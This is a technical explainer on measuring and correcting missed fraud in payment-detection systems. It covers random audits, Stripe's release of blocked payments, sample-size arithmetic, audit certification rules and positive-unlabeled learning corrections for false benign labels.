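The frauds that people eventually report can show how badly the detector misjudged them. The bank groups them by the score each payment had when it passed. It should count only reports that arrived within, say, 90 days of the payment, because an older round has otherwise had more time to collect them. The 80 and 60 reports in the opening table might divide like this:

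| Score when the payment passed | Reports from round one | Reports from round two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 50 | 10 |

The total number of reported frauds fell, but the number that the detector had rated as almost certainly safe tripled. False benign labels would produce this pattern, but so would thieves getting better at imitating customers.

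Engineers can distinguish these causes by scoring the 30 frauds with the old version. They should first remove earlier missed frauds from the customers' payment histories, since these could distort both versions' scores. If the old version also scores the 30 frauds below 0.1, the thieves have probably changed their methods. If it scores most of them above 0.5, the detector has probably changed, although thieves who had tested the new version could also cause this result.

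A score of 0.1 sometimes means something different in a new version of the detector. Grouping payments into bands by rank, such as the lowest-scoring 50%, avoids this problem. The method still covers only reported frauds, so if c is close to zero for some type of attack, that type will hardly appear in any band.

### Loss totals from outside

A bank's accounts record money lost to fraud, including customer refunds and written-off debts. These totals can include frauds that were never correctly labeled in the training data. For instance, when a lender writes off the debts of made-up people, its accounts include the loss even if nobody relabels their earlier purchases.

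If losses per million euros of payments rise while measured recall stays at 88%, the detector may be missing a larger share of attacks. But losses also rise if thieves attack more often or steal larger amounts. With true recall fixed at 60%, twice as many attacks of the same size cause twice the losses. A few very large thefts can distort a month's total, and some losses take months to appear or are never noticed.

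Tax and colleagues describe a common precaution in which a company releases a new model to a small group of users and watches for faults before extending it to everyone. This could also make loss totals more informative. If a bank chose the group at random and kept the old model for its other customers, thieves would face both models during the same weeks. A general increase in attacks would affect both groups, so higher losses under the new model would point to the model itself. The cause could still be an ordinary fault rather than false labels, and a small group may have too few frauds for a clear answer.

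It makes sense to combine several of these checks, because a bank that relies on only one won't know what that check misses. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* makes this point about drift detection. If the new version misses attacks in the trusted set that the old one caught, replayed attacks start getting through on its release date, and it was trained on frauds labeled benign, false labels are a much better explanation than a change in thieves' behavior. If it still catches the old attacks and both versions give newly reported frauds low scores, thieves have more likely adopted new methods.

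An attack that every version misses, no tester knows about and nobody reports will get past all of these checks except perhaps the loss totals. No analysis of the observed data alone can rule such attacks out, so the bank also has to check some payments that nobody has reason to suspect.

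## Auditing a random sample of cases

A random audit can find attacks that no customer reports and no tester knows about, because people check cases chosen at random. A bank could run an audit in five steps.

1. Draw payments by chance, some from those the detector passed and some from those it blocked. Every payment needs some chance of selection, or the audit will reveal nothing about payments like it.
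2. Record each payment's selection probability at the time of the draw, along with its score and the detector's decision.
3. Find the true label without relying on the detector. The auditor shouldn't see the score, and should ask the customer where possible, since a thief may have copied everything else that makes a payment look normal.
4. Give each audited payment a sampling weight of one divided by its selection probability.
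5. Divide the audited payments at random into a test set and a training set, keeping each customer's payments together, and never train on the test set.

Suppose a bank's detector passes 980,000 payments and blocks 20,000. Auditors check 4,900 of the passed payments (1 in 200) and find 10 frauds. They also check 200 of the blocked payments (1 in 100) and find 120 frauds. The weights are 200 for passed payments and 100 for blocked ones, so the detector has missed about 2,000 frauds and caught about 12,000. Its estimated recall is 12,000 out of 14,000, or 86%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 120 out of 130, or 92%.

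Audited labels are expensive, so engineers want to train on all of them and can easily neglect to hold out the audit sample. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) derives guaranteed lower limits on recall from audits, but the guarantees hold only if engineers keep the audit sample out of the data they use to design the system. The guarantees also depend on auditors never making mistakes, which is optimistic for fraud.

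### How Stripe audited blocked payments

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk by Manapat published in 2018, describes two fraud models that the payments company Stripe trained a year apart. Stripe trained the first on nine months of payments, left about 60 days for disputes to arrive, and blocked every payment that scored above 50 out of 100. The second model used the same features, method and amount of data, but did much worse, both in tests and in use.

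The first model had been blocking payments for a year, so Stripe never learned what would have happened to those payments, and the second model couldn't learn from them. Manapat agrees that fraudsters also adapt, which people often blame for such a drop, but doesn't think this explains so large a change. In an earlier abstract under the same title, Manapat writes that a new model trained on the remaining payments will be biased towards the fraud that the old one let through.

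If the first model blocked 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, for example, the second would have only the 10,000 that the first had missed to learn from, so it might fail to recognize the obvious frauds. The same thing happens in the group model when blocked cases drop out of training. The test data had the same gap, so even a good second model would have looked worse on them.

Stripe's remedy was to let through a few of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. Manapat illustrates this with invented figures for a million payments, in which Stripe lets through a random 5% of the high-scoring ones.

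| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Frauds among those allowed through | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated frauds | 10,000 | 80,000 |

The model would have caught an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 0.89. To train the next model, engineers leave out the payments that stayed blocked and give each released payment a weight of 20, whether or not it turned out to be fraud.

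Releasing the same share of payments at every score wastes money. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so Stripe would learn little by releasing it and would probably lose the money, whereas a payment that scores 51 could easily be genuine. Stripe therefore releases a smaller share of payments as the score rises. In Manapat's examples, the chance of release is 30% at a score of 55, 20% at 65, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100.

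The weights then differ from payment to payment, but the arithmetic is the same. One of Manapat's examples has four payments with known outcomes:

- Two scored below 50, so each has a weight of 1. One was fraud.
- A genuine payment that scored a little above 50 had a 25% chance of release, so its weight is 4.
- A fraud that scored 65 had a 20% chance, so its weight is 5.

Frauds have a total weight of 6, and 5 of that is above the threshold, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. Precision is 5/9, or 56%. Stripe can use the same records to evaluate a policy of blocking only payments that scored above 62. Recall would stay at 83% and precision would rise to 100%. Stripe can test any number of new models and thresholds this way without running each one on live payments.

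Very large weights make the estimates unstable. If Stripe releases one in 10,000 of the payments that score 100, each released payment counts as 10,000 payments. Stripe calculated precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, and the results jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left it.

The draws also have to be independent, which they aren't if a thief tries the same card again and again. Manapat's solution is to release or block a customer's whole payment session. This also improves security. If each attempt had its own 5% chance of release, a thief who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. With one draw for the whole session, the chance stays at 5%.

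### Fraud among the payments that passed

Stripe's method repairs only the data on blocked payments. An unreported fraud that passed keeps its default benign label.

Suppose cardholders report all the obvious frauds that Stripe releases but only half of the better-disguised ones that score below 50. Stripe would then have missed 20,000 frauds, not just the 10,000 it knows about. True recall would be 80% instead of the estimated 89%, and the 10,000 unreported frauds would enter the training data labeled as legitimate payments. If cardholders reported the same share of fraud at every score, the errors would cancel out and the recall estimate would be correct, but the unreported frauds would still be labeled legitimate.

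The email service Hotmail audited both the mail its spam filter delivered and the mail it blocked. *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, by Chang, Yih and McCann, describes how Hotmail polled more than 200,000 volunteers a day in 2007. Hotmail picked a message at random from each volunteer's incoming mail, whether the filter had sent it to the inbox, to the junk folder or for deletion. It then sent the volunteer a special copy and asked whether the original was spam or good mail. Spam in the inbox could therefore get a correct label even if the recipient would never have reported it, and so could good mail that the filter had thrown away.

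The sample excluded mail from known spammers on Hotmail's block lists, because Hotmail deleted it immediately. Each volunteer also got at most one request a day, so a message to someone who received 200 emails had a much smaller chance of selection than a message to someone who received two. If Hotmail drew one message a day per volunteer, it could correct this by weighting each answer by the number of messages the volunteer received that day. Weighting can't correct for the deleted mail, because none of it could be selected. Chang and colleagues report that, in internal studies, the sample was a reasonable approximation of the mail Hotmail users received.

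Volunteers may also differ from other users, and not all of them answer. The researchers had about 2.7 million labeled messages from April and May 2007, or roughly 44,000 a day, so many requests probably went unanswered.

Even the people who answered didn't always agree. Between 8% and 21% of all the messages belonged to mass mailings that some recipients called spam and others called good. The lower figure counts only mailings where each side had at least 20% of the votes. The researchers call such mailings gray mail, and many were newsletters or advertisements that some people wanted. Labeling fraud depends less on personal preference, but auditors still need a written rule for borderline cases, such as a cardholder who disputes a purchase by a family member.

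A bank could copy the scheme by asking randomly chosen customers whether they made a particular payment, also picked at random. This would probably have exposed the €900 transfer in the opening example. It would help less when a scammer has persuaded the customer to pay, because the customer would say yes.

### How many cases to check

Missed attacks are rare among passed cases, so an audit of a small random sample often finds none. If one passed payment in 1,000 is a missed attack, the chance that an audit of n random payments finds none is 0.999^n. Auditing about 3,000 payments therefore gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

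Under the "rule of three", a bank that checks n payments and finds no fraud can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, according to *Missing data as data*. A clean audit of 300 payments is therefore compatible with a fraud rate of about 1%, or 10,000 frauds per million payments.

Finding one attack shows that the problem exists but gives little information about how common it is. To estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 96,000 audits. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, says that 10,000 examples are enough to estimate a filter's performance quite accurately. This is reasonable for email, where spam is common. For the bank, 10,000 audits of passed payments would find only about 10 frauds, so the true rate could be anywhere from about half the estimate to nearly twice it.

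A bank can save effort by leaving payments that customers have already reported out of the audit. In Dhama's count of 10,000 frauds, about 3,500 were approved and had not been reported by the time of training. These are roughly one in 270 of the unreported payments, so 3,000 audits would find about 11. The bank can also pool several months of audits, though some of the evidence will then be older.

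### Checking more of the risky cases

Auditors find more attacks per hour if the bank samples more of the cases that look risky, and the weights keep the estimate correct on average. Wei, Zufall and Jia tested this in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024) on 1.7 million online comments, of which about 100,000 were toxic. Their stand-in for a moderation system, a simple keyword filter, caught only 33% of the toxic comments. It was still right about nearly 95% of all comments, because most were harmless and it did not flag them.

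To measure recall without labeling every comment, the researchers used a second classifier to sort the passed comments into bins by estimated risk. They labeled a few comments from each bin, then did most of the remaining labeling in the bins where the labels varied most. In a bin where nearly every comment is harmless, a few labels are usually enough. The best versions needed up to half as many labels as plain random sampling for the same precision. A poor second classifier makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the recall estimate, because people supply the final labels.

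The image-sharing site Pinterest runs a daily audit on this principle, which Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe. The audit measures how many of the views on the site go to content that breaks its rules. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (score^γ + ε)

where the score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models, γ controls how strongly the draw favors high scores, and ε is a small positive number that gives every item some chance. With γ at 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

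Favoring high-scoring items too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, raising γ, the strength of this preference, from 0 to 1 made the 95% interval around the estimate 46% narrower. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-scoring violations had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

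This matters more for missed attacks than for ordinary violations. Dobi and colleagues gave most of their simulated violations high scores, but a missed attack gets a low score. Suppose a bank lets through a million payments, including 1,000 missed attacks, and can audit 3,000 of the million.

| | Plain random audit | Audit favoring higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of the 100,000 higher-scoring payments (400 attacks) | 300 | 2,000 |
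| Audits of the 900,000 lowest-scoring payments (600 attacks) | 2,700 | 1,000 |
| Attacks found, on average | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Chance of finding none in the lowest-scoring group | 17% | 51% |

The second audit finds almost three times as many attacks, but about half the time it finds none of those that best fooled the detector. The bank then estimates around 400 missed attacks instead of 1,000.

Past errors can also be a misleading guide to which cases to audit. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated audits of 4,000 artificial records in which the quantity of interest changed but everything visible stayed the same. With about 100 audits, a plan that concentrated on the kinds of record where errors had occurred before produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% for uniform random audits. The scenario was deliberately severe, but a thief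 who switches to a method the bank has never caught creates a similar situation. A bank that samples by score should therefore reserve a fixed share of its audits, perhaps half, for uniform random sampling.

### How many audits break the loop

In the group model's main example, half the cases are attacks (p = 0.5), and outsiders discover 30% of those attacks (c = 0.3). The detector keeps missing the group because fewer than 20% of the group's cases are labeled harmful (t = 0.2).

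Suppose auditors check a random share a of the cases, and engineers simply correct those labels in the training data. The share of attacks with the right label rises from c to c + (1 − c) × a. For the detector to flag the group, this has to reach t/p, or 0.4:

0.3 + 0.7 × a = 0.4

so a is 1/7, or about 14%. The bank doesn't know which group has the problem, so it would have to check 14% of all payments, or about 143,000 in every million. One month at that rate would be enough for this group, which stays flagged once the detector has flagged it, but even that would be far too expensive for most banks.

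So many audits are necessary because the correct labels have to outweigh the false ones. If engineers estimate the group's harmful share from the audited cases alone, the false labels don't affect the estimate. About half of the audited cases will be attacks, whether the bank checks ten or a thousand. If the bank audits ten cases from the group, it has about a 99% chance of finding at least two attacks, which is enough for the estimate to reach 20%.

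| Cases in the group, out of a million | Audits needed if corrections join the other labels | Audits needed for about ten in the group |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 143,000 | 50,000 |
| 2,000 | 143,000 | 5,000 |
| 20,000 | 143,000 | 500 |

A separate sample therefore needs far fewer audits for large groups, while either kind of audit can miss a small group for a long time. Auditing only ten cases can also cause false alarms. In a group where only 5% of cases are attacks, there is a 9% chance that ten audits will find two or more. Auditors should check another 20 or 30 cases from a group before the bank starts blocking it.

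### Old audits and new attacks

Audit results describe the past, and thieves may change their methods before the labels arrive. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that past audits can't guarantee anything about the present level of fraud without an assumption about how fast it can change.

The proof compares two banks with identical records, including all past audits and the scores of today's payments. Every payment that the detector approves today is genuine at the first bank and fraudulent at the second. The labels for today's payments haven't arrived, so any rule that uses only the records must reach the same decision at both banks. If the rule certifies that at most 2% of approved payments are fraud, it is wrong at the second bank. More past audits wouldn't help, because their results would also be the same at both banks.

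Fraud at a real bank doesn't jump from 1% to 100% overnight, so Deng has the bank state a limit on how fast it can rise. The bank takes the largest daily increase it considers plausible, multiplies it by the average age of the audit labels, and adds the result to its risk estimate. Deng's rule for deciding which payments a detector may handle alone has seven steps.

1. Draw audits at random, with the same probability for every case.
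2. Use only the labels that have arrived.
3. For each score threshold under consideration, count the audits and the errors, and work out the labels' average age. The period that the audits cover must be fixed before anyone sees the errors.
4. Calculate an upper limit on the error rate and add the allowance for change. Certify the threshold only if the total is within the bank's risk limit.
5. Approve automatically up to the highest certified approval threshold, and block automatically from the lowest certified blocking threshold. If no threshold qualifies, switch off that automatic action.
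6. If the two ranges overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send all other cases to human reviewers, and count the audits as part of the same workload.

Deng works through one day of online purchases. Auditors had checked 6,643 earlier payments with scores of 0.0373 or lower and found that 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent. The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, under the bank's limit of 2%, so the rule certified automatic approval. It approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to reviewers. Including 308 audits of approved payments, people had 798 cases to check. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) turned out to be fraudulent.

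That certificate assumed that the fraud rate among these payments didn't change. The labels were 15 days old on average, and the margin was 0.094 percentage points. If the bank thought the rate could rise by more than about 0.006 points a day, it couldn't have certified this threshold.

Older labels also raise the number of audits needed. If auditors find no errors, the minimum number is

n = log(δ) / log(1 − (α − ρ))

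where α is the risk limit, ρ is the total allowance for change and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong certificate. With α at 0.1%, δ at 5% and no allowance, this gives the same 3,000 audits as before. If the allowance uses up half of the risk limit, the number doubles to about 6,000. If it uses up the whole limit, no number is enough. (Deng's actual rule needs more audits, because it tests many thresholds repeatedly and has to guard against a lucky result.)

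Deng tested the rule by simulating the audits on three public datasets, with labels arriving after three periods. A period was a day for the online purchases, an hour for the card payments and one of the dataset's time steps for the bitcoin transactions.

| | Online purchases | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on fraud among approved cases | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Audit rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
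| Handled automatically | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Checked by people, including audits | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Fraud among approved cases | 1.38% | 0.013% | 1.93% |
| Handled automatically if risk may rise by 2.5% of the limit per period | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |

The first five rows assume no change over time. On average, fraud stayed within the limits. In the last row, allowing the fraud rate to rise by 0.05 percentage points a day almost eliminated automation for online purchases.

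Understating the allowance makes a wrong certificate much more likely. In a stress test where the true risk was slightly above the limit, Deng found that the rule gave a wrong certificate at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, but up to 61% with half of it and almost always with none. Past audits don't help much in choosing the allowance. Deng tried to derive it from the earlier part of each dataset, but the data were too sparse to rule out changes many times larger than the risk limit.

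Raising the audit rate can either reduce or increase the share of cases people have to check. For online purchases, they had to check 27% of cases at an audit rate of 5%, 23% at 10%, and 38% at 30%. With too few audits, the rule didn't have enough evidence to approve payments automatically, while too many audits took up the time that automation was meant to save.

A bank would probably get worse results than these. Each simulated audit revealed the dataset's label, so no auditor was fooled, and a fraud that the dataset listed as genuine stayed hidden. The rule also limits the number of frauds but not their value. In the card data, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

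### Auditors who miss attacks

A person who checks thousands of genuine payments may stop looking closely. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking payments is a different task, but missed frauds make up even less than 1% of payments.

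One remedy is to plant known cases among the real ones, as airports do by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials that all contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. But when there were two kinds of target, the benefit was greater for the kind the researchers planted more often.

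A bank can measure how many frauds its auditors overlook by planting past frauds among the cases they review, provided it leaves the planted cases out of its fraud estimate. If auditors recognize 35 of 50 planted frauds, their recall is 70%, and the bank can divide the number of real frauds they find by 0.7. But the bank can plant only attacks it knows about. Auditors may recognize far fewer of the attacks that no one has detected yet, so the corrected number could still be too low.

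False accusations distort the estimate in the other direction. Suppose auditors check 10,000 passed payments, 10 of which are frauds. They recognize 7 of the frauds but also wrongly label 0.1% of the genuine payments as fraud, which adds about 10. The audit then shows 17 frauds, most of them false. A standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues use when errors become large enough to matter, is

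true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

where r is the share of frauds that auditors recognize and f is the share of genuine payments that they mislabel. Here it gives (0.17% − 0.1%) / (0.7 − 0.001), or 0.1%, which is correct. The bank has to know f very accurately for this to work, so when there are only 17 positives, it is usually simpler to have a second auditor check them all. A second look at the other 9,983 would cost far more, and it is the only direct way to find the three frauds that the first auditors missed.

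If auditors rely on the same evidence as the detector, they will probably miss many of the same attacks, however many cases they check. It is better to spend more time on fewer cases, for example by calling the customer on a number the bank has held for years.

### Cost and harm

At 15 minutes each, 3,000 audits take 750 hours, or almost five months of one person's time. Pinterest cut its labeling costs by more than 90% by having a language model label the content while people checked a random sample of its labels. This suits content that anyone who has read the policy can recognize as a violation. But a language model can't determine whether a customer made a payment from only its amount, time and recipient.

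Auditing passed cases does no harm beyond the cost and some loss of privacy, because those cases went through anyway. Releasing blocked cases, however, lets real attacks succeed. In Manapat's example, 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent. At an average of €50 each, they would cost €200,000. Manapat suggests agreeing on a monthly budget for such losses, such as $10,000, and spending most of it on payments just above the threshold.

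The Google guide recommends letting 1% of all traffic skip the filter. A filter that blocked 75% of unwanted messages would still block at least 74%. The guide warns that this becomes less practical for a filter that blocks 95% or more. The extra messages are then a larger share of what gets through. The number of unwanted messages that reach users rises by 3% for the 75% filter and by 19% for the 95% filter.

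Managers may refuse to let even a small random sample bypass the detector. *Beware of False Positive Accumulation* (2018), by a data scientist who built a fraud model for IMVU, calls such a bypass the obvious way to find wrongly blocked customers. But the data scientist found it hard to persuade a fraud manager to deliberately let people steal, especially when Visa severely penalizes companies with too many chargebacks.

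A cap can make the risk easier to accept. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) presents a lending method that approves some applicants from groups with too few known outcomes, while keeping the expected share of bad loans among all approved ones below a chosen limit. On public income and credit data, this improved the models for all the groups studied but made them slightly less useful overall. The cap limits the lender's overall risk, but it doesn't protect the individual victim of a fraud that a bank released as an experiment. The bank should at least refund victims automatically and exclude payments large enough to ruin someone. It needs another way to check the excluded payments, because they have no chance of release.

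Auditors can often check a blocked case without releasing it. An investigator can call the customer while the payment is on hold, an analyst can run a suspicious program on an isolated machine, and a reviewer can read a request that a safety classifier blocked without letting the model answer it. These checks take more work than waiting for a complaint, and some customers won't answer the phone. But where a missed attack could cause serious injury, as with instructions for a weapon, releasing even a small random share of blocked cases is unacceptable.

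## Retraining without learning from false benign labels

An audit might give a bank a few thousand correct labels, but its training data also include millions of payments that it recorded as legitimate because nobody complained. Before retraining, engineers have to decide what to do with these default benign labels. The simplest methods need only good records. Others estimate how many of the payments labeled benign were actually attacks, using assumptions that attackers can make false.

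### Recording where each label came from

If a database stores only "fraud" or "legitimate", engineers can't distinguish a payment that an investigator cleared from one that nobody looked at. A bank should therefore store four more things with each label:

- its source (an investigator, a customer, a random audit or nobody)
- the date it arrived
- the detector's version, score and decision at the time
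- the case's chance of selection, if the bank drew it at random

Engineers can then leave the unchecked benign labels out of training. In the group model's main example, 100 of a group's 200 payments are attacks, and customers report 30 of them. If the other 170 payments are left out, only harmful labels remain in the group, so the detector flags it. But the detector would also flag a group with one reported fraud and 10,000 genuine payments. The method works only if the bank has enough checked benign cases of every kind, for instance from an audit.

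A milder version keeps the unchecked labels but gives them less weight. If each counts as half a case, the group's harmful share is 30/(30 + 85), or 26%, which is above the 20% flagging threshold. However, halving the weight of every unchecked label has the same effect in this model as lowering the threshold to 11%, so the bank will also stop more genuine payments.

It makes more sense to reduce the weight of benign labels only where the lack of a report is weak evidence that a payment was legitimate, as with very recent payments or types of fraud that victims rarely report. Even then, down-weighting can't reveal fraud, because if nobody reports any in a group, the share of that group labeled harmful stays at zero.

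### Relabeling after a late discovery

When a customer reports an old fraud, engineers should correct its label in every stored copy of the training data. Investigators can then look for similar payments, such as those to the same recipient or from the same device. In the example, they need to find only ten of the 70 unreported attacks to raise the harmful share to 0.2, enough for the next version to flag the group.

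*BreachRadar* (2020) automates a related search for "points of compromise", the places where thieves obtained card details, such as a hacked shop. It found them with precision and recall above 90% when thieves had used only 10% of the stolen cards. A bank could then watch or replace the other stolen cards.

Somebody still has to check each similar case, because if the bank automatically relabeled all 170 unreported payments in the group as fraud, 100 of those labels would be wrong. The search also needs at least one discovered attack to start from, so it can't find a type of attack that nobody has reported. The bank can't use these cases to estimate recall, because investigators chose them for their resemblance to known fraud.

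### Treating unreported cases as unlabeled

Engineers can also treat cases labeled "legitimate" as unlabeled and estimate how many of them are attacks. Researchers call this positive-unlabeled learning, because the only certain labels are the positive ones (here, "fraud").

The standard formula uses the labeling rate, which is the share of all attacks that get a harmful label by any route, including the detector's own alerts. For missed attacks alone, it is the same as the outside discovery rate, c. If every attack has the same chance of a label, the observed harmful share is the true share multiplied by the labeling rate. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, turned this around:

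true harmful share = observed harmful share / labeling rate

Suppose a bank's detector catches 43% of attacks and customers report 30% of the rest, so the average labeling rate is 0.6. The bank divides every group's observed share by 0.6. The table shows the result for groups in which half the cases are attacks (p = 0.5), with a threshold of 0.2.

| Labeling rate in the group | Observed harmful share | After dividing by 0.6 | Next version |
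|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Flags the group |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Flags the group |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.083 | Misses the group |

Without the correction, the detector would miss the second group. The correction lowers the critical labeling rate from 0.40 to 0.24, but the detector still misses a group with a labeling rate of 0.1.

Elkan and Noto point out that dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. So if investigators check the 100 highest-scoring payments each day, the correction doesn't change which payments they see. It helps only when the bank compares scores with a fixed threshold.

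Elkan and Noto also give a version for training. It counts each unlabeled case as partly harmful and partly benign, with a harmful part of

w = ((1 − L)/L) × (g/(1 − g))

where L is the labeling rate and g is the observed harmful share among similar cases. In the second group, g is 0.15. With L at 0.6, each of the 170 unlabeled payments counts as 0.12 of an attack, which adds about 20 attacks to the 30 reported ones. With L at 0.3, the group's own rate, each counts as 0.41, which adds the correct 70.

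The labeling rate is hard to estimate. Elkan and Noto train a model to predict which cases have labels, then use its average score on held-out labeled cases as the estimate. In a test on artificial data, 20 held-out cases gave an estimate of 0.193, and the true rate was 0.2.

But this works only if cases that look like the labeled attacks are nearly always attacks. If half of them are legitimate, the average score is half the labeling rate, and the bank divides by 0.3 instead of 0.6. Thieves who imitate customers create this kind of overlap.

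Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, had similar trouble estimating the rate. They studied firms in the Greek energy market and treated every firm without confirmed fraud as unlabeled. In an artificial test, a third of the fraudulent cases had no label. The model estimated 23%, so the data hardly changed the 24% the researchers had assumed beforehand.

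The ranking of real firms was more useful. The tax authority had already independently reinspected two of the six highest-ranked firms and found both noncompliant, which is encouraging but a very small sample. The model also used links between firms, because a firm can falsify its own figures but has less control over whom it trades with. A bank could similarly look at the accounts that receive its customers' money.

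### Attackers lower the labeling rate

The formula assumes that every attack is equally likely to be labeled. This is false in a feedback loop, because investigators label the attacks that the detector flags, while missed attacks are labeled only if an outsider reports them. The correction is therefore too small for the kinds of attack that the detector tends to miss. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, describes the general problem, in which the most obvious positive cases are the most likely to be labeled. Elkan and Noto tested their methods on a protein database, where the positive cases don't try to avoid detection as attackers do.

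*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the labeling rate differ between cases. A labeled attack with a labeling rate of e stands for 1/e attacks, so 1/e − 1 similar ones must be among the unlabeled cases. The method gives each labeled attack a weight of 1/e and adds a benign copy with a negative weight of 1 − 1/e, to cancel out the missed attacks recorded as benign.

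In the group where customers report 30 of 100 attacks, e is 0.3. Each report counts as 3.33 attacks and −2.33 benign cases. The 30 reports therefore add up to 100 attacks and −70 benign cases, which reduces the 170 benign labels to the correct 100.

But the bank has to know e, which it can't estimate from its records without further assumptions. If 15% of cases are labeled harmful, it could be that half the cases are attacks and people report 30% of them, or that 15% are attacks and people report them all. Bekker and colleagues suggest assuming that e depends on only a few features, which for a bank might be the country and the type of shop. That assumption fails if reporting also depends on how well the thief imitates the customer.

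*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* also criticizes existing methods for requiring either each example's probability of being labeled or overly restrictive assumptions. A small audit helps more here than a more sophisticated formula, because twenty random checks in the group would find about ten attacks in the first case and three in the second.

### Dhama's correction, stage by stage

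Dhama's *Causal Label Recovery in Payment Networks*, published in May 2026, proposes a more elaborate method, the Sequential Triply Robust Estimator, meant to correct for declined payments, unreported fraud, late labels and wrong labels together. Its simplest form has five steps.

1. Estimate each payment's chance of getting through the three stages before a label arrives, which are approval, reporting and arrival in time. Multiply the three chances to get q. In Dhama's count of 10,000 frauds, q is 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.625, or 0.25.
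2. Give each payment with a label a weight of 1/q. Here the weight is 4, so the 2,500 frauds whose labels arrived stand for all 10,000.
3. Train a model to predict every payment's chance of being fraudulent, including payments without a label.
4. Adjust the labels that did arrive for known error rates.
5. Combine the prediction with the label and train the new fraud model on the results.

The formula for the fifth step is

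corrected value = f + (O/q) × (y − f)

where f is the prediction, y is the adjusted label, and O is 1 if a label arrived and 0 if not. A payment without a label keeps its prediction. A payment with a label also corrects for similar payments that have none.

Suppose the prediction is 0.1 for each of the 200 payments in the group, but half of them are attacks. The bank learns the true status of a random 30% of the payments, made up of 30 attacks and 30 genuine payments. Each of these attacks adds 0.9/0.3, or 3, to the total correction, and each genuine payment subtracts 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. The average correction over all 200 payments is 0.4, which raises the estimate from 0.1 to the correct 0.5.

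The adjustment for wrong labels is the earlier correction for auditors' mistakes, applied to each label:

y = (label − a) / (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of genuine payments labeled as fraud and b is the share of frauds labeled as genuine. With a at 10% and b at 5%, a fraud label becomes 1.06 and a genuine label becomes −0.12. These look odd individually, but they average out to 1 for frauds and 0 for genuine payments.

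The full version makes a separate prediction after each stage, so it can use new information as it arrives, such as an identity check after approval. Dhama proves that the estimated fraud rate approaches the true rate as the data grow if, at each stage, either the estimated chance or the corresponding predictions are right. So a bank that knows its approval rules well but models reporting badly can still estimate the fraud rate correctly if its predictions for the reporting stage are right. Under further conditions, no comparable estimator is more precise in large samples. Dhama also proves that using only the observed labels generally leaves an error that more data won't remove.

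In the paper on fraud types, Dhama proves that estimating each type separately and adding the results is more precise than using one set of probabilities for all types. In one illustration, pooling the types loses about 36% of the efficiency.

All these results assume that every payment has some chance of getting a label, that the bank knows or can estimate the label error rates, and that the recorded features explain any connection between fraud and labeling. If thieves suddenly change their methods, the estimated chances may be out of date, and Dhama warns that the correction is then unreliable until the bank re-estimates them.

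Dhama reports no test of the method on real or simulated data. According to the paper, direct validation is "not possible" because nobody has the true labels. Dhama suggests indirect checks, such as whether the estimated fraud rate stays the same when engineers wait longer for labels. But a researcher could hide some labels in a fully labeled dataset and see whether the method recovers the true rate, and a bank could compare its estimates with the results of a random audit.

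### Why complaints don't fit the method

The method assumes that, among approved payments with the same recorded features, genuine and fraudulent payments are equally likely to get a label. This is a serious problem for labels that come from complaints, because customers rarely dispute genuine payments, so almost all the labels are fraud labels. Bekker and colleagues had already pointed out that ordinary inverse weighting can't be used when negative cases never get a label.

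Customers report 30 of the group's 200 payments, and all 30 are attacks. Dhama recommends estimating the chance of a report from all approved payments, which gives 30/200, or 0.15. Even if the predicted attack rate is already correct at 0.5, each report adds 0.5/0.15, or 3.33. Averaged over the 200 payments, the correction is 0.5, which raises the estimated attack rate to 1 when only half the payments are attacks.

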